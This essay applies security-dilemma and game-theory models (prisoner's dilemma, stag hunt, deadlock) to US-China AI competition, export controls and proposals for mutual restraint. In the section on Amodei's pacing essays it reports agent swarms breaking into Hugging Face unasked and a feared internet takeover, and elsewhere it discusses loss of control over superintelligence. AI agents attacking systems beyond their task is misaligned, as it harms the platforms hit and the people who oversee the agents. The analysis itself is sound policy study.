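# US-China Escalation over Dual-Use AI: Game-Theoretic Models and the Evidence

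## The security dilemma, its games and dual-use AI

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Their companies mostly build products for ordinary customers, such as chatbots, coding assistants and translation tools. The same models on the same chips can also search software for weaknesses, sort satellite images or steer drones. Because AI has both civilian and military uses, it is called a dual-use technology, and each government can see the other's commercial progress as a threat. Since 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, and China has responded with controls on minerals that chipmakers and weapons makers need. Moves like these, which raise the cost or danger to the rival, are escalation. Restraint means moving more slowly or doing less than a state could. Some writers want the United States to race ahead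 and deny China the means to follow, some want restraint on both sides, some would rely on the threat of sabotage, and some think "race" is the wrong word.

Much of this argument borrows ideas that political scientists developed to explain competition over battleships, railways and nuclear missiles. The central idea is the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make another state less safe, so the other responds in kind. John Herz, a German-born political scientist, named it in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950), in the first years of the atomic stand-off between the United States and the Soviet Union. Herz thought the stand-off was an extreme case of a very old problem. Wherever groups live side by side with no authority above them, each has to worry about attack and gathers power to be safe. This makes the others less safe, so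 they prepare for the worst, which gives everyone more reason to worry even if nobody wants conquest.

Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) showed how to apply the security dilemma case by case. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but states rarely have such options. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size inevitably threatened any other country with trade and colonies. When Germany built its own fleet, the British Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, complained that the two positions were not equal, because a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British victory at sea would bring Britain any closer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half right, since Germany did build its fleet against Britain, but the British tended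 to forget that German trade and colonies were already vulnerable to the Royal Navy.

### Offence, defence and telling them apart

In Jervis's account, the severity of the security dilemma depends on the offence-defence balance and distinguishability. The offence-defence balance is whether the available technology makes attacking or defending easier. Distinguishability is how well an outsider can tell defensive capability from offensive, or civilian from military.

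The offense-defense balance involves two questions that are easily confused. The first is how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces. The second is whether striking first is advantageous, given the forces both sides already have.

Jervis argues that arms races depend on the cost of defence relative to offence. As a hypothetical example, suppose fifty cents of defence offsets a dollar of offence. If one state adds $100 million, its rival spends $50 million to restore its safety, the first state responds with $25 million, and the spending levels off at a total of about $200 million. If offsetting a dollar takes more than a dollar, each response is larger than the last and the race has no natural end. In a crisis, the advantage of striking first matters more, because if whoever moves first wins, a state that fears attack has a reason to start a war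 it doesn't want.

Putting the balance and distinguishability together gives Jervis's four cases.

| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders cannot tell offensive from defensive forces** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors and may strike first. | The dilemma remains, but both sides can be fairly safe at once. |
| **Outsiders can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression can pay. Peaceful states get some warning. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive forces. |

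Jervis puts most of history in the top right cell, since fortifications usually come with armies and mobile guns that could also support an attack. Europe before 1914 came closest to the doubly dangerous case. Leaders act on what they believe about a technology, and Bismarck's quick victories had led them to believe that offence had the advantage. In fact, trenches and machine guns heavily favoured defence. Had governments understood this, they would have been in the doubly stable case.

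His example of distinguishability is nuclear weapons. A land-based missile can retaliate against cities or destroy the other side's missiles in their silos, so a rival who sees a hundred new ones learns little about why they were built. The submarine missiles of the 1970s were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, and they couldn't find other submarines, so each side could build as many as it liked without endangering the other's ability to retaliate. The ability to hunt submarines was the offensive capability.

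Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, disputes that the dilemma varies in this way. On this view, great powers always face it, and it almost always makes them compete for the means to security. If so, AI's place in the table would reveal little about how the United States and China will behave. The interwar years are evidence for Jervis, because Britain and France expected defence to dominate and adopted a fairly relaxed posture towards Germany. But the evidence is awkward, because Hitler's Germany had different aims and concentrated on finding ways around the stalemate.

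### Spirals and deterrence

Much therefore depends on what the rival is like. Jervis's earlier book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), contrasts two models, which are summarised in the MIT OpenCourseWare handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*. In the spiral model, a state punishes its rival and expects better behaviour. The rival becomes frightened or offended and behaves worse, and the state concludes that the punishment was too mild. In the deterrence model, a state makes concessions and expects better behaviour. The rival sees weakness, demands more, and does not believe the threats when they finally come. In both models a mistake leads to war, and following the advice for avoiding one mistake leads to the other.

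Jervis quotes a 1949 Senate hearing that shows how a participant sees the spiral. Secretary of State Dean Acheson testified that the NATO treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression, and that any nation claiming to be its target should recall the biblical line about the guilty who flee when nobody is chasing them. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection proved Soviet guilt. British leaders made the opposite error in the 1930s. Having concluded that the First World War was avoidable, they treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances.

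According to the handout, a state should prefer threats when its rival is an aggressor and knows it, when the rival's claims are illegitimate and it knows that too, when the rival is strong enough to credit any concession to its own threats, and when the thing it demands would add to its power to demand more. Chips meet the last condition in a way that soybeans do not, because processing power that a country buys this year trains its models next year. The condition about the rival's aims is harder to apply, because an insecure state and an ambitious one can want the same chips.

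Sources also disagree about whether a spiral requires misperception. A lecture note from MIT OpenCourseWare reserves the term "spiral model" for conflicts driven by misperception and treats tragic spirals caused by security competition as something different. The 1997 article *The Security Dilemma Revisited* holds that the security dilemma gives the spiral model a rational foundation, since states that want only security can end up competing and damaging their relations. Which view is right affects the remedy, because hotlines and summits can clear up a misunderstanding but do much less for two governments that understand each other and still have reason to arm.

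### Four games

Game theory is a way of writing those reasons down. Let each state either cooperate, which here means restraint, or defect, which means racing or escalating. A state then gets one of four payoffs:

- T (temptation), if it defects alone
- R (reward), if both cooperate
- P (punishment), if both defect
- S (sucker), if it cooperates alone

Governments reasoned this way before the theory existed. Jervis reprints a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain built and Russia did not, Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage (T). If Russia built alone, Britain would be much worse off (S). If both built, the two lines would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for nothing (P). The memorandum recommended building and did not mention the possibility that neither side would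 build (R).

The players' choices depend on the order of the four payoffs. The standard prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own. In the matrices below, 4 is best and 1 is worst, and each cell gives the state's own payoff first and its rival's second.

Prisoner's dilemma (T > R > P > S):

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
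| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a state gets a higher payoff from defecting whether its rival cooperates (4 rather than 3) or defects (2 rather than 1). The only equilibrium is therefore mutual defection, which here means a race, though both states would prefer mutual cooperation. If the game is played only once, trust does not prevent the race, because a state certain of its rival's restraint would still defect.

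Stag hunt (R > T > P > S):

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt takes its name from Rousseau's hunters, who eat well if all of them hold their posts around a stag and poorly if one runs off after a rabbit. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium here and the best outcome for everyone, but mutual defection is also an equilibrium. Which one occurs depends on what each side expects, and Jervis points out that these expectations are fragile, because a hunter who voices doubt about the others gives them a reason to doubt him.

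Chicken (T > R > S > P):

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. Leaving aside randomised choices, the game has two equilibria, and in each of them exactly one driver swerves. The game predicts brinkmanship and sometimes a crash, as each side tries to convince the other that it cannot or will not swerve.

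Deadlock (T > P > R > S):

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

Both states race, and both prefer this to mutual restraint. They therefore have no bargain to reach, and neither has made a mistake by not reaching one.

Deadlock deserves more attention than it gets. Wagner's *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983) argued that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually poor models of international conflict. Oye's *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985) advised checking for deadlock before asking why two states failed to act on a common interest. If even one government prefers racing over mutual restraint, the two are in deadlock, and no agreement on restraint can leave both better off.

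Two countries race in the prisoner's dilemma, in deadlock, and in a stag hunt where cooperation fails, so intense competition between the United States and China over AI does not settle which game they are in. Swapping just two neighbouring payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma ranking produces a different game. Swapping R and T gives the stag hunt, swapping S and P gives chicken, and swapping P and R gives deadlock. Analysts who agree about nearly everything can therefore recommend opposite policies because they differ over one comparison, such as whether being first is worth more than avoiding the danger of a hasty race.

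### Two thresholds

Governments interact repeatedly, which changes the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each state cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. A payoff in the next round counts δ times as much as the same payoff in the current round, where δ is between 0 and 1. *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) interprets δ as the probability that the interaction continues. A more impatient state also has a lower δ.

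A state that goes on cooperating receives R in every round:

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

A state that defects today receives T once and P ever after:

T + δP/(1 − δ)

Cooperation is at least as good when R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying through by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The numerator is the one-time gain from cheating, and the denominator is that gain plus R − P, the loss in each later round. With the payoffs in the matrix, the threshold is (4 − 3)/(4 − 2), or one half. *Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter with worked code, gets the same threshold with T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1. The threat to defect forever is credible because mutual defection is an equilibrium of the single round, so neither side gains by cooperating alone.

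This formula does not include S, the payoff from being exploited, although Jervis thinks the fear of exploitation drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. S is absent because the formula assumes each state already knows its rival is following the rule. If a state instead gives even odds to a rival that follows the rule and a rival that always defects, the same algebra requires δ to be at least (T + P − R − S)/(T − S), which is two thirds with the payoffs above. Cooperation may therefore be too risky to start even when the states could sustain it once it was under way.

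Oye adds three conditions that matter a great deal for AI. A state must be able to detect a defection to punish it. Leaders must also care about later rounds, which those in a final term tend to discount. That concern fits Donald Trump's second term better than Xi Jinping's rule, which has no fixed end. Most importantly, one round must not change the payoffs of the next. Military budgets come close to meeting this condition, but a successful surprise attack does not. A decisive lead in AI might not meet it either, because a state that gained one would have little to fear from later punishment. Oye sets aside the old objection that cooperation unravels backwards from a known last round, because governments generally do not know which round is the last. But two governments that both expected a decisive AI system in, say, 2029 would nearly have a known last round.

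The stag hunt needs no repetition, only confidence. Let q be the chance, as a state sees it, that its rival will cooperate. Cooperating is then worth qR + (1 − q)S, and defecting is worth qT + (1 − q)P. Cooperating is at least as good when q(R − T) ≥ (1 − q)(P − S), which rearranges to

q ≥ (P − S)/((R − T) + (P − S))

P − S is what a state loses by trusting a rival that defects, and R − T is what it gains by trusting one that cooperates. With the payoffs in the matrix, both differences are 1, so the threshold is again one half. Both thresholds equal one half only because the payoffs are evenly spaced, and Oye grants that nobody can measure the real differences between payoffs precisely.

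The direction in which the threshold moves is more useful than its level. *Decoherence-controlled collective criticality in a two-dimensional quantum Stag Hunt* (2026), a physics paper that begins from the ordinary game, uses payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0. The only change from the matrix above is that S drops from 1 to 0, which raises the threshold to two thirds. When the outcome of being the only one to show restraint is worse, a state needs more confidence that the other will show restraint before it will risk doing so itself. The American argument over the hydrogen bomb was partly about S. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead meant near-certain catastrophe.

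In chicken, a state has less reason to cooperate the more confident it is that its rival will give way. With the payoffs in the chicken matrix, it should cooperate only if it thinks the chance of that is no more than one half. A convincing promise of restraint therefore leads the other side to show restraint in a stag hunt but encourages it to bully in chicken. Oye notes that repetition may also make chicken worse, since a driver may refuse to swerve in one round to be feared in later ones.

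### Why AI is hard to place

Placing AI in Jervis's table first requires judging whether its offensive and defensive uses can be distinguished. Jervis observes that states were especially alarmed when a rival built railways with no commercial value, because only a military purpose could explain them. AI almost always has commercial value, and a data centre full of advanced chips has an obvious business purpose. A foreign analyst who counted every chip in it would still not know whether they were being used to answer customers' questions, probe another country's networks or train software for a drone, and the operator could switch between these jobs without moving any machines.

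Meserole (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*, described AI as an enabling technology that militaries were building into tanks, aircraft, submarines, command centres and supply systems, so there is no single weapon to look for. Strategists were unsure how a rival would use AI and even less sure how powerful it would become. The argument still holds up, although AI models have changed greatly since then. Meserole also argued that strict export controls on both sides would leave each government guessing more, because each country learns something about what the other's AI can do from commercial markets.

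*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Scholars in this field tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, chiefly because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, but they accept that it could include a military arms race. Critics of the analogy add that AI is digital and hard to detect, and that private companies develop much of it. Hatz uses "dual-use" loosely, for technology that can bring great benefit or great harm. Dual-use in the civilian and military sense is what contributes to a security dilemma, because a danger that threatens all states equally gives none of them a reason to suspect another.

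The offence-defence balance is also unclear. A model that finds software flaws helps owners repair them and intruders exploit them, and which side benefits more depends on how fast owners install the repairs. Jervis described the same problem with military hardware. Anti-aircraft missiles look purely defensive, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) think smaller wars are likely to speed up military competition in AI. They write that whether this raises the risk of war between great powers depends partly on whether the new technologies favour offence or defence, a question they leave open.

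The answer may also differ from one field to another. Cheap drones might make an invasion harder while AI-assisted sensing made submarines easier to find. The sensing would matter more, because it would expose the hidden submarines that let each nuclear power feel safe without threatening the other. A navy could develop such sensing simply to protect its shipping.

I would put AI in the table's upper row for now, where outsiders cannot tell the two kinds of capability apart, though better inspection could change that.

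Whether dual-use AI favors offense or defense is still an open question, and the record of 1914 suggests that governments may act confidently on their own view long before anyone knows the correct answer.

### Who leads

As of December 2026, American companies have the strongest publicly released models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Chinese developers make the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. These trail the American leaders by some months. The leading laboratories also have stronger unreleased models, so the public ranking is an imperfect guide, and rival governments have to guess what those models can do.

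The American side's lead is firmer in chips. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the processors that most leading developers want. TSMC manufactures them, largely in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own. Huawei leads China's effort to replace Nvidia's processors. Estimates of the resulting gap in compute (the processing power available to train and run models) vary widely.

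## The case for racing ahead and denying the rival

Washington can try to stay ahead of China by speeding up its own AI companies, by slowing down China's, or both. The case for doing both assumes that the first country to reach a decisive AI capability gains a lasting military advantage, and that China would not stop if the United States did. If both are true, slowing down would only put the United States in second place. It would receive S, the payoff for showing restraint alone, which on this view is close to losing a war. Export controls are then worthwhile even if American chipmakers lose a lot of sales, because the controls weaken China directly.

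In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank that favours talks with Beijing. The same month, President Trump declared that whoever wins AI, wins, a line that *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) quotes with approval. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which is critical of this thinking, traces it to a belief that whoever first reaches something like artificial general intelligence (AGI) will win by using it for strategic gain. AGI here means AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks.

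Bessent's remark is a good answer to calls for the United States to stop alone, but most people who discuss a pause want a mutual one, according to the Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. The post says that the campaign group Pause AI, for example, wants a treaty that China would also sign. So the fact that China is not pausing now is not enough to justify racing. China would also have to be unwilling to stop on any terms the United States could accept, or unable to prove that it had stopped.

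### Why waiting looks pointless

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a formal version of the argument, built on a contrast with nuclear deterrence. Suppose a nuclear power is considering a first strike. Let V be the value of a successful strike, π the chance that it destroys the rival's arsenal before the rival can retaliate, D the damage if it fails, and I a cost the attacker pays either way. A state that waits survives, so striking is worthwhile only if

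πV − (1 − π)D − I > 0, or V > (I + (1 − π)D)/π

If I = 10 and D = 100, figures invented for illustration, V must exceed 120 when the strike has an even chance of working and 1,000 when the chance is one in ten. Submarines that survive a first strike push π, the chance of success, towards zero, which raises the threshold for V. Worse retaliation also raises it.

The paper's model of the AGI race has no equivalent of those submarines. A country whose AGI obeys it dominates the other in every field, so coming second is worth almost nothing. Waiting doesn't make a catastrophe less likely either, because the rival carries on. Since the danger is the same either way, it doesn't affect a state's choice between racing and waiting. Two governments could therefore agree that AGI might kill everyone and both still hurry to build it.

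The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but the assumptions are strong. If two hurried programmes are more dangerous than one, or if a country in the lead can use extra time to make its systems safer, then waiting does reduce the danger and D affects the decision again. The model also assumes domination, but how much a lead matters depends on what it lets one side do to the other, and for how long. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop, but points out that drones need minerals, factories and engineers as well as good models, and that one country might have the better model while the other has more AI working in its factories.

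### Root's sequence of games

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for the nonprofit research organisation RAND, begins with a simpler game and adds complications.

In the model, the United States and China first play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs ordered T > R > P > S. Mutual cooperation yields the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage, because defecting means hindering the other country, not just working fast. American chip controls and Chinese mineral controls are mild examples of the behavior the model predicts.

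Root then adds "wonder weapons", destabilising weapons that might come with an AGI breakthrough. These can naturally be read as raising T for the country that gets them and lowering S for the one that doesn't. The order of the payoffs stays the same, but the stakes of each choice go up.

Playing many rounds can sustain cooperation in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, but Root finds that repetition makes the competition worse here. The threshold for cooperation, δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), suggests one way this could happen. If a wonder weapon raises T from 4 to 10 and nothing else changes, the threshold rises from one half to (10 − 3)/(10 − 2), or seven eighths.

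Root's next addition is the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, which increases the instability again. A government that holds back now has to worry about what its rival will do to it in the meantime, as well as about losing the race. (Whether a country that was falling behind would really attack is a harder question than the model can answer.)

The last addition is the only one that does not strengthen the case for racing. Root lets risks accumulate during the race: misuse, the spread of dangerous systems to others, and misalignment, in which AI pursues aims that its makers did not intend. These risks hurt both countries and could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. In the prisoner's dilemma matrix, suppose that any defection, by one side or both, does the same amount of harm to each country. Once that harm is greater than 1, T falls below R while P stays above S, and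 the game becomes a stag hunt. The outcome of another RAND model, also a prisoner's dilemma, depends on how this harm compares with the prize for being first.

Nonproliferation is narrower than restraint, though. Washington and Beijing could cooperate to keep dangerous models from terrorists while still racing each other just as hard.

### When the rival's loss counts as a gain

Maximising economic growth is an odd goal for two governments that fear each other. If China's growth pays for missiles, an American strategist may prefer a smaller gain for both countries to a larger one. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026), a paper mostly about the cost of checking AI's work, defines a state's security utility as its own capability minus a rivalry weight, w, times the rival's capability. As w rises from 0 to 1, the state goes from valuing only its own capability to valuing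 only the gap between its capability and the rival's.

To see the effect of the weight, suppose the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma matrix are the capability each country ends up with. Cooperating means leaving the other country alone, and defecting means hindering it.

| Outcome for the state | Security utility | w = 0.5 | w = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It alone hinders (T) | 4 − w | 3.5 | 2.5 |
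| Neither hinders (R) | 3 − 3w | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Both hinder (P) | 2 − 2w | 1 | −1 |
| It alone is hindered (S) | 1 − 4w | −1 | −5 |

At w = 0.5, the state still prefers R to P, and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. At w = 1.5, it prefers P to R, which makes the game deadlock. The preference switches at w = 1, where the game is zero-sum.

A government with a weight w above 1 would give up one unit of its own capability to destroy less than one unit of its rival's, which is extreme. Deadlock would be rare if it required such a weight, but the matrix treats the two countries as equals, and they aren't. Suppose that with free trade in chips the United States would reach a capability of 10 and China 8, while with controls on both sides they would reach 9 and 5. The United States prefers the controls if 9 − 5w > 10 − 8w, which is true for any weight above one third. China prefers them only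 if 5 − 9w > 8 − 10w, which requires a weight above 3. The leader can therefore prefer controls on both sides while the follower prefers trade, even if they care equally about relative power.

With the same numbers, the terms of a deal matter a lot. If China lifts its mineral controls but the chip controls stay, the United States gets 10 and China remains at 5. The United States gains whatever its weight, but China is worse off at any weight above zero, because its own capability hasn't changed and its rival's has grown.

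### Slowing down inside the lead

In June 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, testified at a House committee hearing on why American AI must lead. *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025) argues that winning the race is necessary but not sufficient, because the United States must also get safety right. By the autumn of 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought these two aims had come into conflict. To achieve both, he proposed keeping China short of compute so that American companies could slow down.

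Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because companies were using it to build more capable AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had asked them to attack it. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. Amodei dismissed the 2023 calls for a pause because he considered the models of the time too weak to teach researchers much. With the newer models, he thought, even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

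The plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
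3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as that is possible, and take the difficulty of verifying compliance seriously.

Amodei argues that in the second step, American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. If they slow by more, he warns, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. Those projects would take the risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and if nothing went wrong, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Shultz's *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (2026) quotes and attacks this passage.

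The lead is therefore a limited resource, and most of what Amodei asks of Washington in the essay would enlarge it. He wants the United States to sell China no powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. He also calls for better security at AI companies and action against unauthorised distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said that Chinese laboratories use distillation to make up for their shortage of compute. In *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, published in May 2026, Anthropic had already said that the task was largely to avoid wasting an advantage that democracies hold.

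*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, is mostly about American legislation. The legislation would include a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company could use a much more capable model to improve later ones. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first. The essay's third step is now coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Amodei applauds the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting incidents and backs three export-control bills, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

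Amodei wants a year or two, but Chan told the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party in April 2026 that China's best models are behind by "several months or more". An American slowdown might slow Chinese companies too, to the extent that they learn by distilling American models, but nobody knows by how much. So the plan depends on chip controls to widen the American lead.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks no realistic lead would be enough and that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. By the group's modelling, the 60-to-90-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. Lifland would have the United States pause first, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If Beijing still seemed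 determined to race, the fallback would be for American companies to resume, as slowly as they could without losing, while Washington worked to slow China down.

Leavy objects from the other direction that the budget leaves out part of the race. Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, and users downloaded one family, Qwen, three billion times in six months. Much of the developing world may come to build on Chinese AI, which would give China leverage over those countries. Leavy argues that inspections and release tests would make it harder for American companies to compete there, and that a lead at the frontier would not make up for this.

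### The same reasoning in Beijing

China's plans for AI predate the chip controls. Chan cites a 2017 national development plan and the more recent "AI Plus" initiative, both meant to bring AI into manufacturing, healthcare, scientific research, education and government. The country's military and security agencies have also long wanted AI for defence and attack. Export controls and a shortage of capital now hold back its laboratories, particularly the start-ups.

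When Amodei's first essay appeared, China's commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes how the state-run Global Times gathered researchers to expand on this. Technology policy commentator Xiang Ligang said that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, which gives it a commercial interest in restricting them. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute said that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe AI as the technology that will settle national security and the future of civilisation.

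Liu's remark contains most of the case for self-reliance. If AI is strategic infrastructure, a country cannot let its rival decide how many chips it may have. Buying American chips when Washington allows it would leave China exposed to the next change of policy, so China needs to make its own, even if they are worse and cost more at first. This argument rests on the same premises as the American one, that being first matters enormously, the other side will not stop, and slowing down alone is the worst choice. An American who finds it persuasive has to expect Chinese officials to find it persuasive too, and each new control gives them another reason to believe it.

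One reply from supporters of racing is that the two countries are not interchangeable, because democracies would write better rules for AI than an authoritarian state would. Anthropic's paper makes this argument. It is a reason for Americans and their allies to prefer an American lead, but not for Beijing to accept one.

A better reply is that China would race anyway. The 2017 plan supports this up to a point, since it came five years before the first big chip controls and cannot have been a response to them. But a plan to put AI into factories and hospitals falls well short of a plan to race for AGI. If each government assumes that the other will never stop, both will keep racing and so confirm each other's assumption, as in a stag hunt where both players defect because each expects the other to.

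Sarah Kreps goes further in an essay for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), arguing that accelerating AGI development could make the strategic relationship more stable. Bauschard fears that an overwhelming American lead would instead be destabilizing, because China would think its chance to act was running out.

The strongest reply in defense of racing is that China may have as much reason to accelerate as the United States, but it cannot train models on chips it doesn't have. By this reasoning, making Beijing angrier matters little as long as the controls slow China's AI more than they speed up its chip industry. That claim can be tested against the record since 2022.

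Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not sign an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. Salib would therefore have the United States use the same advantage differently, by threatening to throttle trade unless China accepts a deal that binds both countries. The threat only works if Washington is willing to hold off when China agrees. Amodei's version seeks coordination but keeps the export controls in place throughout, so it offers Beijing much less in return for slowing down.

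## The case that restraint serves both countries

A deal like Salib's holds only while each government prefers it to racing. Several philosophers and AI researchers think each already has reason to, because a race to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field) is a bad bet even for the country that wins it. On this view, a government that cared only about its own survival and power would still want both sides to hold back, and would hold back itself if it trusted the other to do the same.

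Proponents of restraint claim that R, the payoff when both countries hold back, is larger than T, the payoff for continuing while the rival holds back. This would make the situation a stag hunt. The claim is strong because a state that is certain its rival has stopped could carry on alone and win, and proponents have to explain why it would pass up that chance.

### The Manhattan trap

In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Katzke and Futerman (2024) answer this kind of proposal in *The Manhattan Trap*. They grant its premises that superintelligence would give its first builder a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to protect themselves. They do not defend either premise, but argue that anyone who holds both should expect a race to go very badly.

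The first argument for restraint is the risk of war. An advantage over a nuclear power is decisive only if it can stop that power from retaliating. A Chinese government that understood this would see a nearly finished American project as a threat to its existence. It might judge a limited preventive strike on data centres or chip plants, perhaps by cyberattack, to be less dangerous than waiting until it was weaker. Better security would not solve this problem for the United States, because China would have more reason to attack if it could not keep pace by stealing the research.

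The premises also imply that losing control of the system would be both more harmful and more likely. A system that can defeat a superpower's armed forces can also defeat those of the country that built it. The advantage is decisive only if it arrives quickly, because rivals could otherwise catch up or interfere, and fast progress leaves little time to work out how to control each new system.

Even if the United States avoids war and keeps control of its AI system, the few people who command the system would have the same advantage over other Americans that the country has over China. That would make a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman call this a threat to the democracy that the race was meant to protect. Of the three arguments, this is the weakest appeal to self-interest, because a leader who expected to be in command might welcome that power, and the Chinese Communist Party does not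 govern a democracy.

Katzke and Futerman think a race could avoid a serious risk of war in only three ways:

1. **China has not grasped what superintelligence would mean.** But then China is not racing to build it, and the American reason for racing disappears.
2. **The United States hides how far it has got.** A project this size would show in its energy use, buildings, supply chains and the movements of researchers, and even the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.
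3. **China likes its own chances of winning too much to risk an attack.** That takes a very close race, with almost everything going into speed, so the United States would not have the lead that was supposed to buy time for safety.

The first of these is more viable than it looks because belief comes in degrees. Beijing could take superintelligence seriously enough to fund it but not seriously enough to bomb a nuclear power over it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect many policymakers to dismiss the idea as science fiction, which makes preventive war less likely. They add, however, that the United States did risk nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. War games and history could help show how a country that was falling behind would behave.

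Katzke and Futerman illustrate their stag hunt with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for restraint alone. With these payoffs, the stag hunt formula gives a threshold of 1/((10 − 2) + 1), or one ninth. A government should therefore keep its word if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other side will do the same. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could be far from perfect.

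In another example in the same paper, however, the United States chooses to build superintelligence. It thinks that building carries a 10% risk of losing control, but that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which it counts as equally bad. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% confident of Chinese restraint. For that threshold to fall to one in nine, building would have to end in disaster eight times out of nine. Katzke and Futerman would add the risk of war to the 10%, but nobody knows how large that risk is.

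### What a moratorium has to be worth

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a catastrophe has to be before a state would rather pause than race. In its model, two states each choose to race or pause, and one reaches superintelligence first. If the winner's system is safe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the first-mover advantage, from 0 (the loser does as well as the winner) to 1 (the winner takes all). If the winner loses control of its system, both states suffer the catastrophe and get −C.

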